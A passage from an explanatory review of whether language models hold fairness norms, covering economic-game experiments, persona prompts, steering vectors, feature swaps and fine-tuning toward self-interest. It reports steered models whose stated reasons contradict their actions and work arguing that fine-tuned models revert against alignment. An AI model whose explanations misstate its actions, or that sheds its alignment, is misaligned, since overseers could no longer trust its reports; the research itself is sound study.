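| Phi 4 Reasoning | 44% | 36% | 30% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 44% | 16% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Eight of the ten models offered between 44% and 54% when they played as Player A. Four models offered the user at least 8 percentage points less than they offered a fictional Player B, whereas an assistant that had learned to please people should be most generous to the user. The low offers in the last column are harder to interpret because only the adviser's prompt said that Player A wanted as many points as possible, and the models may have been following that goal.

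Cook and colleagues then fitted Fehr and Schmidt's formula to the offers. As before, beta is the dislike of being ahead and alpha is the dislike of being behind. The eight models that split almost equally had betas of 1.5 to 3.7 and alphas of 1.1 to 2.3. Maverick had a beta of only 0.17, and Gemma's offers never varied, so they could not fit the formula to them. The human averages they cite are 0.42 and 0.49, but it is unclear which is alpha and which is beta, because Cook and colleagues use the two letters the other way round and don't say whether they swapped the human figures to match. The eight models' estimates are well above both averages.

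They conclude that most of the models are more averse to inequality than people are. The offers support this for beta, but they can't establish the size of alpha or beta. The fitted version adds random variation of size λ to the utility of each offer, so a model usually, but not always, chooses the best one. Utility changes at a rate of 2β − 1 as the offer rises towards half, and falls at a rate of 1 + 2α beyond half. The probabilities of the different offers depend only on these two rates divided by λ, so they can't determine alpha, beta and λ separately. For example, the published estimates for OLMo 2 are a beta of 3.7, an alpha of 1.1 and a λ of 0.37, but a beta of 2.2, an alpha of 0.36 and a λ of 0.2 would predict the same offers. The data do show that beta is above one half for the eight models, since otherwise they would have favoured low offers.

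### The same payoffs in a different situation

Cook and colleagues disguised the game as several business decisions with the same payoffs. In one, a landlord can offer a tenant a rent reduction, and receives the full rent if the tenant declines. In another, a traveller back from Japan can sell leftover yen to an acquaintance at a discount or exchange it elsewhere at the full rate. Both prompts ask for advice, so the adviser's version of the plain game is the closest comparison.

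| Model | Plain game, as adviser | Rent reduction | Discount on yen |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 53% | 22% | 39% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 26% | 13% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 23% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 13% | 0% |

The disguise usually lowered offers, and both Llama 4 models offered nothing in the currency versions. However, Phi 4 gave away the same share of the yen as of the plain sum, and Gemma 3 was more generous when it played a landlord.

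A model that made a lower offer here could still have a fairness norm. Few people think a landlord who charges the market rent is treating the tenant unfairly, so someone who always shares a windfall equally might still offer no rent reduction. The yen prompt contains a better test, because one version replaced the acquaintance with a best friend. A model whose norm depends on relationships should favour the friend, but the change had no significant effect on any of the five models.

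The disguise may also work by making the game harder to recognise. Cook and colleagues found that the disguised prompts led models to draw less on the academic literature. Asked for a reason in the plain version, Phi 4 wrote that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. This finding is about the ultimatum game and is irrelevant when a refusal costs the proposer nothing. Some of the near-equal splits may therefore come from confusing the two games.

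### Personas

Cook and colleagues tested seven models with 60 personas from a public dataset, collecting about 25,000 responses from each model. Each persona was a fictional American with an age, a job, a home town and a short character description. The choice of persona explained 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but only 1% to 6% in the other six models. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant, still offered 45% and justified it in an accountant's language.

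These personas had little effect, but none of them told the model to be selfish. Zhang and colleagues changed a single word in the prompt for Llama 3.1 8B. The model gave away 49.1% on average as a "generous" decision maker, 22.1% as a "selfish" one, and 46.4% when the prompt used neither word. So a model can respond strongly to an explicit instruction about how to treat others even when a persona's occupation barely affects it.

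Even explicit instructions do not always produce extreme behaviour. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* gave six models greedy, fair or selfless beliefs and had them bargain over $10 for up to five rounds. According to a corrected version from October 2026, greedy proposers opened with a strategy they had labelled greedy in 896 of 899 games. But they ended up with 60% to 64% of the money on average, less than the 70% or more the researchers expected of a greedy person.

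The paper suggests that training for cooperation kept the models from taking more, but it did not test base models. The rules may also explain the result, because a responder who refused an offer could wait for a better one in the next round, so the final share also depended on what the other side would accept. People keep about 60% for themselves in ordinary ultimatum offers, without any instruction to be greedy.

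Selfish personas also sent money in the trust game. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) tested three chatbots, all long since replaced, between November 2023 and January 2024. It compared the personas with people from an earlier experiment, classed as selfish or unselfish by how much they had given in a dictator game. The table shows the share that first players sent in a single round and the share of their holdings that second players returned.

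| Player | Selfish: sent | Selfish: returned | Unselfish: sent | Unselfish: returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | about 49% | 18% | about 66% | 20% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 23% | 7% | 73% | about 50% |
| Claude | 20% | 0% | 87% | about 38% |
| Bard | 49% | 17% | 66% | about 37% |

A selfish player may send money hoping to get more back. In a single round, the player who returns money gains nothing by doing so, and the selfish Claude persona returned none, as pure self-interest predicts.

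The two groups of people returned almost the same share, so generosity in the dictator game hardly predicted repayment. The chatbots' repayments changed a great deal depending on whether they were labelled "selfish" or "unselfish". They seem to have applied the label to every decision, whereas a person can be stingy with a gift and still repay a favour.

Personas also did little to produce reciprocity. In a six-round version of the game, both selfish and unselfish people sent about 14 percentage points more after their partner's return had risen by 10 points. After the same rise, the chatbots sent at most about 2 points more and often sent less. Ou and colleagues had each chatbot play both sides of several games in one answer, so the results may partly reflect how a chatbot writes up a series of games.

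### Comparison with human personality

*When Artificial Minds Negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2025) offers a firmer comparison with people. The researchers used the Dark Factor of Personality, a measure of what psychopathy, narcissism and similar traits have in common. They wrote five descriptions, ranging from someone who puts fairness before personal gain to someone who ruthlessly exploits others, and gave them to 17 open models. The models played an ultimatum game over €40, in which proposers chose between an equal split and keeping €32, and responders decided whether to accept €8. The human data came from 4,166 people who had played the same game and completed a personality questionnaire.

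As proposers, the models followed the human pattern but exaggerated it. The share of equal splits fell from 91% under the kindest description to 17% under the darkest. Among humans, it fell from 90% for people with the lowest scores to 34% for people with the highest. The prompt may explain the exaggeration, because it asked models to showcase how someone with the described traits would typically react.

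As responders, the models did not follow the human pattern. Each standard deviation towards a darker personality cut people's odds of accepting €8 by about 60%, but raised the models' odds by about 20%. (The paper's introduction and conclusion partly describe the human pattern the other way round, but its results show that people with darker personalities rejected the offer more often.) The models accepted in 69% of cases under the kindest description, 92% under the middle one and 75% under the darkest. Five of them always accepted, whatever the description.

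One reason may be that a dark personality includes spite as well as greed. Refusing €8 costs the proposer €32, which a spiteful person may enjoy. A merely greedy person does better by taking the money, and the dark descriptions are mostly about self-interest. The darkest one mentions taking satisfaction in others' suffering, but this did not make most of the models reject the offer. They rejected most often when playing the kindest character, perhaps because they treat refusal as a way to defend fairness.

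A model that had learned to imitate spiteful people well should have rejected more offers in the dark roles. Post-training may have suppressed retaliation, as Shapira and colleagues suggest. But Ferraz and colleagues did not compare base models with their tuned versions, so the models may instead have taken the role descriptions literally.

### Building a steering vector for altruism

Steering bypasses the prompt and changes the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built a steering vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5 7B as follows:

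1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 moral dilemmas on subjects such as charitable giving and helping coworkers.
2. Sun and Zhang collected answers to each dilemma under five instructions that encouraged altruism and five that discouraged it.
3. They ran each answer through Qwen and recorded the average activations at every layer.
4. GPT-4.1 mini rated each answer for altruism from 0 to 100. They kept only the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the other scored less.
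5. They subtracted the activations for the second answer from those for the first, and averaged the differences over all the pairs.

Subtraction removes much of what the two answers have in common, such as their subject and language, and leaves mainly what separates altruistic answers from the others. While Qwen played a game, Sun and Zhang added the result to its activations at layer 20 of 28:

new activation = old activation + *s* × vector

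A positive *s* pushes the model towards altruism, a negative *s* pushes it away, and a larger number pushes harder.

Without steering, Qwen gave away $15 out of $100 in the dictator game. At a strength of 3 it gave $55, more than an equal split. Negative steering had less effect. Gifts fell slightly as the strength dropped to −2, then rose again with stronger negative steering. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the exact opposite of altruism inside the network. The model also had little room to give less, since it started at $15.

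Strong steering also had side effects. Answers became more alike, some of the stated reasons no longer matched the choice, and the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Steering could also change the model's writing more than its actions. In a game where the model had cost the other player $100 and could compensate them, its altruism ratings tripled as steering strength increased from 0 to 5, but its payments rose by only half.

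A second vector, for forgiveness, widened this gap. It made the model's answers sound more forgiving in every game, but in the trust game the steered model sent less money to a partner who had betrayed it, explaining that a cautious amount of around $30 would help rebuild confidence. Researchers who read only a steered model's explanations could therefore mistake the direction of the effect.

Sun and Zhang also built vectors for how altruistic or forgiving the model predicts others will be. These changed its predictions about other players more than the original vectors did, so the model's own generosity and its predictions about others are at least partly separate internally.

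Cook and colleagues' control vectors work in the same way. They compared prompts that described the model as "a rationally optimizing agent" with prompts that called it "a fair and equitable agent", all set in a version of the dictator game disguised as a scenario about a currency trader. They then added the resulting vector to four models playing the plain dictator game. This moved offers towards zero or towards half, depending on the direction of the push. Cook and colleagues graph the offers but don't report average effects. Even Gemma 3, which had always offered nothing, made more equal offers at extreme strengths. In a job-search task, a similar vector changed how patient Phi 4 was but had no effect on Gemma 3 at any strength.

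### Finding the features behind a gift

A steering vector can change how much a model gives without showing which parts of the network affect that amount. Zhang and colleagues looked for those parts in Llama 3.1 8B with sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of concept-like features, only a few of which are active at a time.

Zhang and colleagues first measured how the activations differed between the "generous" and "selfish" prompts, and how strongly each feature contributed to the difference. They repeated this with eight variations of the prompt pair, using other sums of money and synonyms such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". They kept only features that contributed strongly and in the same direction in all nine pairs, and took the 2,048 highest-ranked features, about 0.02% of the total, as candidates.

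To test whether the candidate features affect gifts, the researchers kept the prompt that calls the model generous but replaced the values of selected features with those recorded under the selfish prompt. Doing this for one group of 328 features lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the gap between the two prompts. Doing it for an equally large random sample of the unclassified candidates lowered the average by only 0.6 points.

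The 328 features are those that were relatively more active on reasoning tasks, such as school mathematics problems, than on tasks like judging the sentiment of a sentence. Another 327 features, relatively more active on the second kind of task, lowered gifts by just 1.0 point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fairness in the model may be linked to deliberation. But some of the 328 features promote words such as "zero", "split" and "50", and features that deal with quantities would be active in mathematics problems anyway.

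They then combined the two groups of features into a steering vector and tested it in other games without a persona. In the trust game, Llama sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% when steered towards generosity and 2.8% when steered away from it. The vector also raised contributions in a public goods game and offers in the ultimatum game. It hardly changed answers to three number puzzles with no social content, so it doesn't simply make the model write larger numbers.

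Without steering, Llama gave away nearly half in the dictator game but sent far less in the trust game, so its near-equal split does not indicate general generosity.

It is also unclear whether the vector represents altruism. When Zhang and colleagues steered the model towards generosity, its minimum acceptable offer as a responder in the ultimatum game rose. An altruist should accept less, so the vector may have more to do with equal division. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) counts a responder as more altruistic if it accepts lower offers, so two vectors that are both called altruism can push a responder in opposite directions.

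Fan and colleagues also compared steering with prompting in Llama 3.3 70B. When told to be altruistic, the model accepted offers as low as 10 tokens out of 100, compared with about 30 normally. A prompt with worked examples could move the lowest accepted offer from about 10 to 40 tokens, depending on how many examples ended in acceptance. A steering vector covered a target range of 30 to 60 tokens. Steering therefore had no clear advantage over a well-designed prompt in this game, although it gave much finer control over the model's willingness to gamble. They also warn that steering too strongly makes the model produce nonsense.

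### Whether easy steering means there is no norm

A model can have a strong default and still follow an instruction to abandon it, just as an actor who always pays their share of the bill can play a miser. Post-training teaches models to take on the roles that users give them. So even if one word can halve a model's gift, the gift may not depend on the prompt alone.

Suppose that an instruction to be selfish divides the odds of an equal split by 400. A model that splits equally in 99% of runs without the instruction would do so in about 20% with it. A model with no preference, which splits equally in half of its runs, would do so in 0.2%. Both models mostly obey, so the instruction's success cannot show which of them had a norm. They differ in how they behave without the instruction and in how strong an instruction it takes to change that behaviour.

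By this standard, some of the best evidence for the sceptical view comes from a prompt that did not ask for selfishness. Mistral Small 3.1 offered 44% to a fictional player and 16% to the user, although the payoffs were the same and neither prompt set a goal. Llama 3.1 8B's giving dropped to 22.1% when it was prompted with the word "selfish", which mainly shows that it follows instructions. The 22.1% could be what remains of a default, but it could also be the model's estimate of what a selfish person gives, since many people give something in the dictator game. A persona prompt can't separate the two explanations.

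Measuring how hard a model is to steer would help, but researchers would need a common scale. A steering strength of 3 isn't comparable across vectors and models, because the vectors differ in length. Researchers could instead compare the smallest change to the activations, relative to their normal size, that makes a model stop splitting equally in most runs. They would also need to test random vectors of the same size, since a large enough disturbance can disrupt any behavior.

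The experiments show that a single set of weights can produce both generous and selfish play. Llama 3.1 8B can still play selfishly after instruction tuning, and Gemma 3, which offers nothing by default, can divide money more equally. Swapping the features is stronger evidence of this than a persona prompt, because the swap reduced the gift while the instruction to be generous stayed in place.

The inheritance and post-training views can both explain these results. None of the experiments compared a base model with its tuned version, so we can't tell from them when the model learned either behaviour. Researchers could test this by building an altruism vector in a base model and adding it to the assistant trained from that model. If the assistant's gifts changed as expected, at least part of the mechanism behind them would have existed before post-training.

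## Whether fine-tuning replaces a norm or leaves it underneath

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, unlike prompts and steering vectors, whose effects end when they are removed. If a model stops sharing after fine-tuning, its fairness norm may be gone, or the training may only have changed when the model acts on it.

Three outcomes are possible when a model is fine-tuned against a fairness norm. Under replacement, the old tendency is gone, so the model behaves in the new way everywhere, and teaching it fairness again takes as much training as teaching a model that never had the norm. Under suppression, the model behaves in the new way in ordinary use, but the old tendency returns under certain prompts or after brief retraining. Under conditional expression, the new behaviour appears only in situations like those in the training data, and the model still shares in other situations without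 any special prompt.

Retraining is the most direct test of whether a norm survives fine-tuning, but it needs a control. Suppose training on 400 examples of selfish play stops a model from splitting equally, and training on 20 examples of fair play brings the equal splits back. The norm looks as if it was suppressed, but a capable model might learn to split equally from 20 examples anyway. Researchers would have to give the same 20 examples to a similar model that had never split equally. Tests with prompts also need a control, because a model told to be fair may only be following the instruction.

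### GPT-4o before fine-tuning

The most detailed evidence from fairness games comes from Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They first had GPT-4o play simplified versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the trust game and the ultimatum game. Each decision had two options, and each game had six sets of payoffs, with 50 runs per set. In their prisoner's dilemma, the second player sees the first player's choice before deciding. In their ultimatum game, the proposer chooses between a 50/50 split and one fixed unequal split, and the responder decides only on the unequal one.

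The model chose a move for each role and estimated how many other participants would make the same choices. The human figures come from 112 people who played the same games in an earlier experiment by van Leeuwen and Alger.

GPT-4o cooperated as first mover in 97% of the prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 30% for people, and its choices hardly changed with the payoffs. Lu and colleagues summarised its play with an extended version of Fehr and Schmidt's formula:

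utility = (1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if the other player used the same strategy − α × amount behind − β × amount ahead

GPT-4o's estimated guilt parameter, β, was 0.61, compared with 0.24 for people. Its α was 0.04, compared with 0.16 for people. Its κ, the weight on the Kantian question of what would happen if everyone acted this way, was 0.05, compared with 0.10 for people.

Some of this cooperation may come from the prompt. The model answered in ones and zeros, and the first sample answer for the prisoner's dilemma stood for cooperating first, then returning cooperation and answering defection with defection. GPT-4o nearly always played this way. When the researchers used the original instructions for human participants as the system prompt, GPT-4o cooperated after a defection 95% of the time instead of 2%. But the sample answer can't be the whole explanation, because o3-mini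 and o4-mini almost never cooperated in the same tests.

### Training a self-interested and a Kantian agent

Lu and colleagues then fine-tuned two copies of GPT-4o on 400 examples each. Every example contained a sequential prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs, a worked calculation and the best strategy under one version of the formula. The self-interested agent's version set α, β and κ to zero, and the Kantian agent's differed only in setting κ to 0.5.

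In one example for the self-interested agent, each player gets 81 points if both cooperate and 38 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 90 and a lone cooperator 34. The second mover should defect whatever the first mover did, since 90 beats 81 and 38 beats 34. The first mover is told to expect that 28% of people cooperate after the first mover cooperates and 11% cooperate after a defection. The expected score is therefore 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 points for cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7 for defecting, so a selfish first mover should cooperate.

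The table gives the percentage of runs in which each player made the stated choice. The third column shows GPT-4o without fine-tuning, prompted to act as a purely self-interested participant.

| Choice | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, selfish prompt | Self-interested agent | Kantian agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma: cooperates first | 30 | 97 | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Dilemma: returns cooperation | 31 | 98 | 100 | 0 | 89 |
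| Dilemma: cooperates after defection | 6 | 2 | 34 | 0 | 6 |
| Trust: invests | 44 | 97 | 92 | 100 | 99 |
| Trust: returns a share | 33 | 95 | 97 | 55 | 88 |
| Ultimatum: proposes 50/50 | 51 | 96 | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| Ultimatum: accepts unequal split | 91 | 92 | 95 | 56 | 49 |

The selfish prompt had little effect on GPT-4o, which still cooperated whenever the first mover did, even though the second mover always earns more points by defecting. With a prompt to show Kantian concern, cooperation in the first two games barely changed, but acceptance of unequal splits fell to 52%.

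Fine-tuning had a much larger effect on behavior in the game used in training, where the self-interested agent never returned cooperation. That agent's estimated β fell to 0.22, but its κ, which had a target of zero, rose to 0.17. The Kantian agent's κ rose to 0.41, close to its target of 0.5, while its β stayed at 0.44.

In the trained game, the self-interested agent cooperated first in every run, although under the beliefs used in training this was the better choice for only one of the six sets of payoffs. This looks like cooperation left over from before fine-tuning, but Lu and colleagues suggest it came from their training data, which contained many cases where cooperating first was correct.

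### An offer of 15 points out of 100

The ultimatum game is more informative because neither agent trained on it, and self-interest makes a clear prediction for the responder. The payoff table implies that both players get 10 points after a refusal, which fits the paper's remark that they then receive "almost nothing". It also fits *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025), a separate analysis of the human data, which notes that all the payoffs in these games were above zero. A responder offered 15 points therefore gains 5 by accepting. These are the acceptance rates in per cent:

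| Proposer/responder | Gain from accepting | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, selfish prompt | Self-interested agent | Kantian agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 30 | 96 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 67 |
| 65/35 | 25 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 72 |
| 70/30 | 20 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 66 |
| 75/25 | 15 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 24 | 60 |
| 80/20 | 10 | 88 | 96 | 100 | 14 | 26 |
| 85/15 | 5 | 81 | 54 | 74 | 0 | 2 |

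The agent trained to maximise its own payoff never accepted the 85/15 split, while o3-mini and o4-mini, which had no such training, accepted every offer. The Kantian agent should also have accepted, since under its formula refusing only destroys points.

The self-interested agent's proposals are easier to justify. It always proposed an equal split, which guaranteed it 50 points. It estimated that only 31% of people would accept an 85/15 split, so it could expect 0.31 × 85 + 0.69 × 10 = 33 points from proposing one. Proposing 85/15 earns more points than an equal split only if more than 53% of people accept. In fact 81% did, so the agent's mistake was its low estimate, which resembled its own unwillingness to accept such a split.

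### A surviving norm or poor transfer

The refusals could come from a fairness norm that survived fine-tuning. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, α measures how much a responder dislikes getting less than the other player. A responder offered *s* points out of 100 refuses if α is above (*s* − 10)/(100 − 2*s*), so someone who refuses 25 points and accepts 30 has an α between 0.3 and 0.5, which would be an ordinary level. GPT-4o had also refused 46% of the 85/15 offers before fine-tuning.

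But the refusals became more common after training. GPT-4o had always accepted offers of 25 points, while the self-interested agent refused them 76% of the time. If training had only left the norm in place, refusals should not have increased. The selfish prompt, by contrast, raised acceptance of an 85/15 split from 54% to 74%. Training might have removed a habit of agreeing that had hidden the norm, but the experiment doesn't test this.

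A simpler explanation is that the agent learned which digits to write. In its training examples, a second mover's correct answer was always 0, and a first mover's was often 1. In the ultimatum game, 1 apparently stood for the equal split and 0 for refusing. The agent answered 1 as first mover in every run of all three games, so it could have been repeating its training answers both when it proposed equal splits and when it refused offers. The tests also limited answers to 20 characters, which left no room for the calculations the examples had taught.

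This habit can't explain everything, since an agent that always wrote 0 would also have refused 40 points. But it may outweigh the payoffs only when little is at stake. The agent almost always accepted when accepting gained it 20 points or more, and did so far less often when it gained less. Swapping the two digits would show whether the format caused the refusals. If it did, the agent would accept 15 points after the swap.

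The trust game gives better evidence that some of the old behaviour survived. The self-interested agent returned a share in 55% of runs, although keeping everything would have earned it more and matched the habit of answering 0. However, the published prompt for this game is inconsistent about which of the first player's moves gives the second player a choice.

The repayments also fell to 9% when Lu and colleagues left cues about the agent's identity out of the fine-tuning. The version trained with the cues may have learned to be selfish mainly when a prompt described it as a strategic decision-maker, which the test prompts did not do. This would be conditional expression. Lu and colleagues conclude that the cues had limited impact, but that is hard to accept given this drop. Without the cues, the Kantian agent also accepted 78% of the 85/15 offers instead of 2%.

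Tests outside these games suggest that neither agent learned its formula as a general preference. When asked how willing it was to buy a self-driving car that protects its passengers at all costs, the self-interested agent answered 0 out of 100 with a family member aboard and 1 with a coworker. GPT-4o answered 14 and 21, so training for self-interest made the model less willing to buy a car that would protect it.

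In a simulated market with two sellers, the competitive price was 1.47 and the price that maximised joint profit was 1.93. A Kantian seller, who asks what would happen if both sellers charged the same price, should charge more than 1.47. When the prompt encouraged competition, two Kantian agents charged 1.44 on average, the lowest price of any pair. Lu and colleagues interpret this as Kantian behaviour, but their formula counts only the sellers' profits. The agents may instead have learned a looser association between morality and low prices.

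The 400 examples clearly changed GPT-4o's play in the game they came from. Poor transfer explains its play elsewhere better than a hidden fairness norm does, except perhaps in the trust game. Lu and colleagues did not retrain either agent on fair play, so their results can't show whether fine-tuning replaced the norm or suppressed it, even in the trained game.

### Training with moral rewards

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used reinforcement learning instead of worked examples to train the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One reward was the model's own points. A second subtracted 3 points whenever the model defected against a partner who had just cooperated, and a third was the two players' combined points. They always prompted the model to get the highest possible score.

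Models rewarded for their own points learned to defect, while those trained on either of the two moral rewards mostly cooperated. Tennant and colleagues also trained models on the selfish reward for 500 rounds and then on a moral reward for another 500. Cooperation rose, but not to the level of models trained on the moral reward throughout. Tennant and colleagues call this unlearning, which they define as giving some principles priority over others, not as removing knowledge. They did not switch back to the selfish reward, which would have tested whether defection had only been suppressed and would return faster the second time.

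The models had partly learned the labels and positions of the moves. The prompt called the moves "action1" and "action2". When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the labels, the selfish model appeared moral and the morally trained models looked worse. The strategies carried over to new labels, "action3" and "action4", but the lower number still stood for cooperation. In another game, both players earned 4 points if they both chose the move labelled as defection and 1 point if they both chose the other. The model trained to maximise combined points kept choosing the move that earned less.

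*MoralReason* (2025) argues that the test games are too similar to the training game to show that the moral strategies generalise. *Pedagogical Games* reports wider transfer. It found that moral rewards in purely numerical games reduced harmful actions in unrelated environments by up to 35%, but only after training on repeated public goods games, not after training on reciprocity between pairs. Lu and colleagues and Tennant and colleagues both trained on two-player games, so a different game might have changed their models more broadly.

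### Training on human choices and judgements

If post-training made models more generous than people, training on human decisions might restore the selfishness people show. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) released *Centaur*, their model of human choices, as an adapter for Llama 3.1 70B. The adapter is a small set of added weights that leaves the original ones unchanged, so researchers could play the same fairness games with it on and off. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions how much such a model's accuracy reveals, since a model can predict people's choices without choosing the way people do.

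Training a model on fairness judgements can make it match human answers more often without teaching it a human norm. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) fine-tuned two models on 1,190 human answers about whether allocations were fair. Phi-4 became more accurate on some questions, but only because it answered "Yes" every time, which was the most common human answer. Gemma 3 27B lost more than 40% of its accuracy on questions that compared allocations.

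*NormGym* (2026) found a similar gap between learning a task and using a norm. Its best training method raised the rate at which a model completed tasks while following unstated norms from 0% to 13.7%. But the model still hardly revised its idea of the norm after seeing how others behaved or what they punished.

### Training fairness away

In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) come closest to removing a fairness norm and checking whether it returns. They took everyday rules about fairness and cheating that people had written for an existing dataset, and had GPT-5 mini write a self-interested counterpart to each. They then trained adapters for three open models on either the original rules or the self-interested ones.

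The models faced dilemmas in which, for example, an assistant in a personnel department finds that favouritism decided an appointment. It can process the decision quietly or leak the evidence to the better candidate. Nguyen and colleagues classified the reasons that the models gave. These are the results for Llama 3.2 11B:

| Version | No added prompt | Prompt for honesty and fairness | Prompt for norm-breaking |
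|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% principles, 40% rules or policy | 100% principles | 85% self-interest |
| Trained on reversed rules | 85% self-interest | 100% principles | – |

One prompt was enough to remove the self-interested reasons from the retrained model's responses, as we would expect if fine-tuning had only suppressed the original norm. But the opposite prompt made the original model give self-interested reasons just as often as the retrained one. The reasons may therefore show only that both models follow the system prompt. Each percentage comes from only 20 responses and describes the model's stated reasons, not its choices.

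Training on the reversed rules can apparently replace one model's default but leave most of another's in place. Self-interested reasons rose to about 65% in Pixtral 12B, though many of that model's answers were incoherent. In Qwen 3.5 9B, about 70% of the reasons still appealed to moral principles.

Fine-tuning itself caused some of the damage. On a separate test with everyday situations, Llama's answers were consistent and matched the accepted norm 90% of the time before training and 19% after training on the reversed rules. Training on the original, fair rules also lowered the figure from 90% to 67%. Comparing only the first two figures would therefore overstate the effect of the selfish content.

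### Reverting towards pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) argues that fine-tuned models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining. In every model and dataset tested, training a later checkpoint on an earlier stage's data gave a lower training loss than training an earlier checkpoint on a later stage's data. The paper also describes a rebound, in which training a model against its post-training quickly brings back the pretrained behaviour.

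*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) explains the argument by noting that pretraining uses vastly more text than alignment does, so it has a much stronger hold on the model. The theory also predicts that more thoroughly aligned models revert faster. In the original experiments, models trained on more positive examples performed better at first but deteriorated faster when later trained on negative ones.

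None of these experiments involved dividing money, and a lower training loss does not by itself mean that old behaviour has returned. The theory also does not predict whether a reverting model would become more or less fair, because pretraining text contains both generous and selfish people. If post-training changes what a model expresses more than what it knows, as Shapira and colleagues claim, reversion could likewise make the model more or less fair. Reversion might also explain why even documents about exploitative users made Kumar and colleagues' Qwen model more trusting.

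Reversion could still help to separate the inheritance and post-training views. Researchers could fine-tune an open assistant on ordinary web text unrelated to sharing, then compare how much it gives with how much its own base model gives. If post-training produced the equal splits, this neutral training should move the assistant's giving towards the base model's. If pretraining produced them, the equal splits should persist, and training on the same text should help to restore them in a copy first trained to be selfish.
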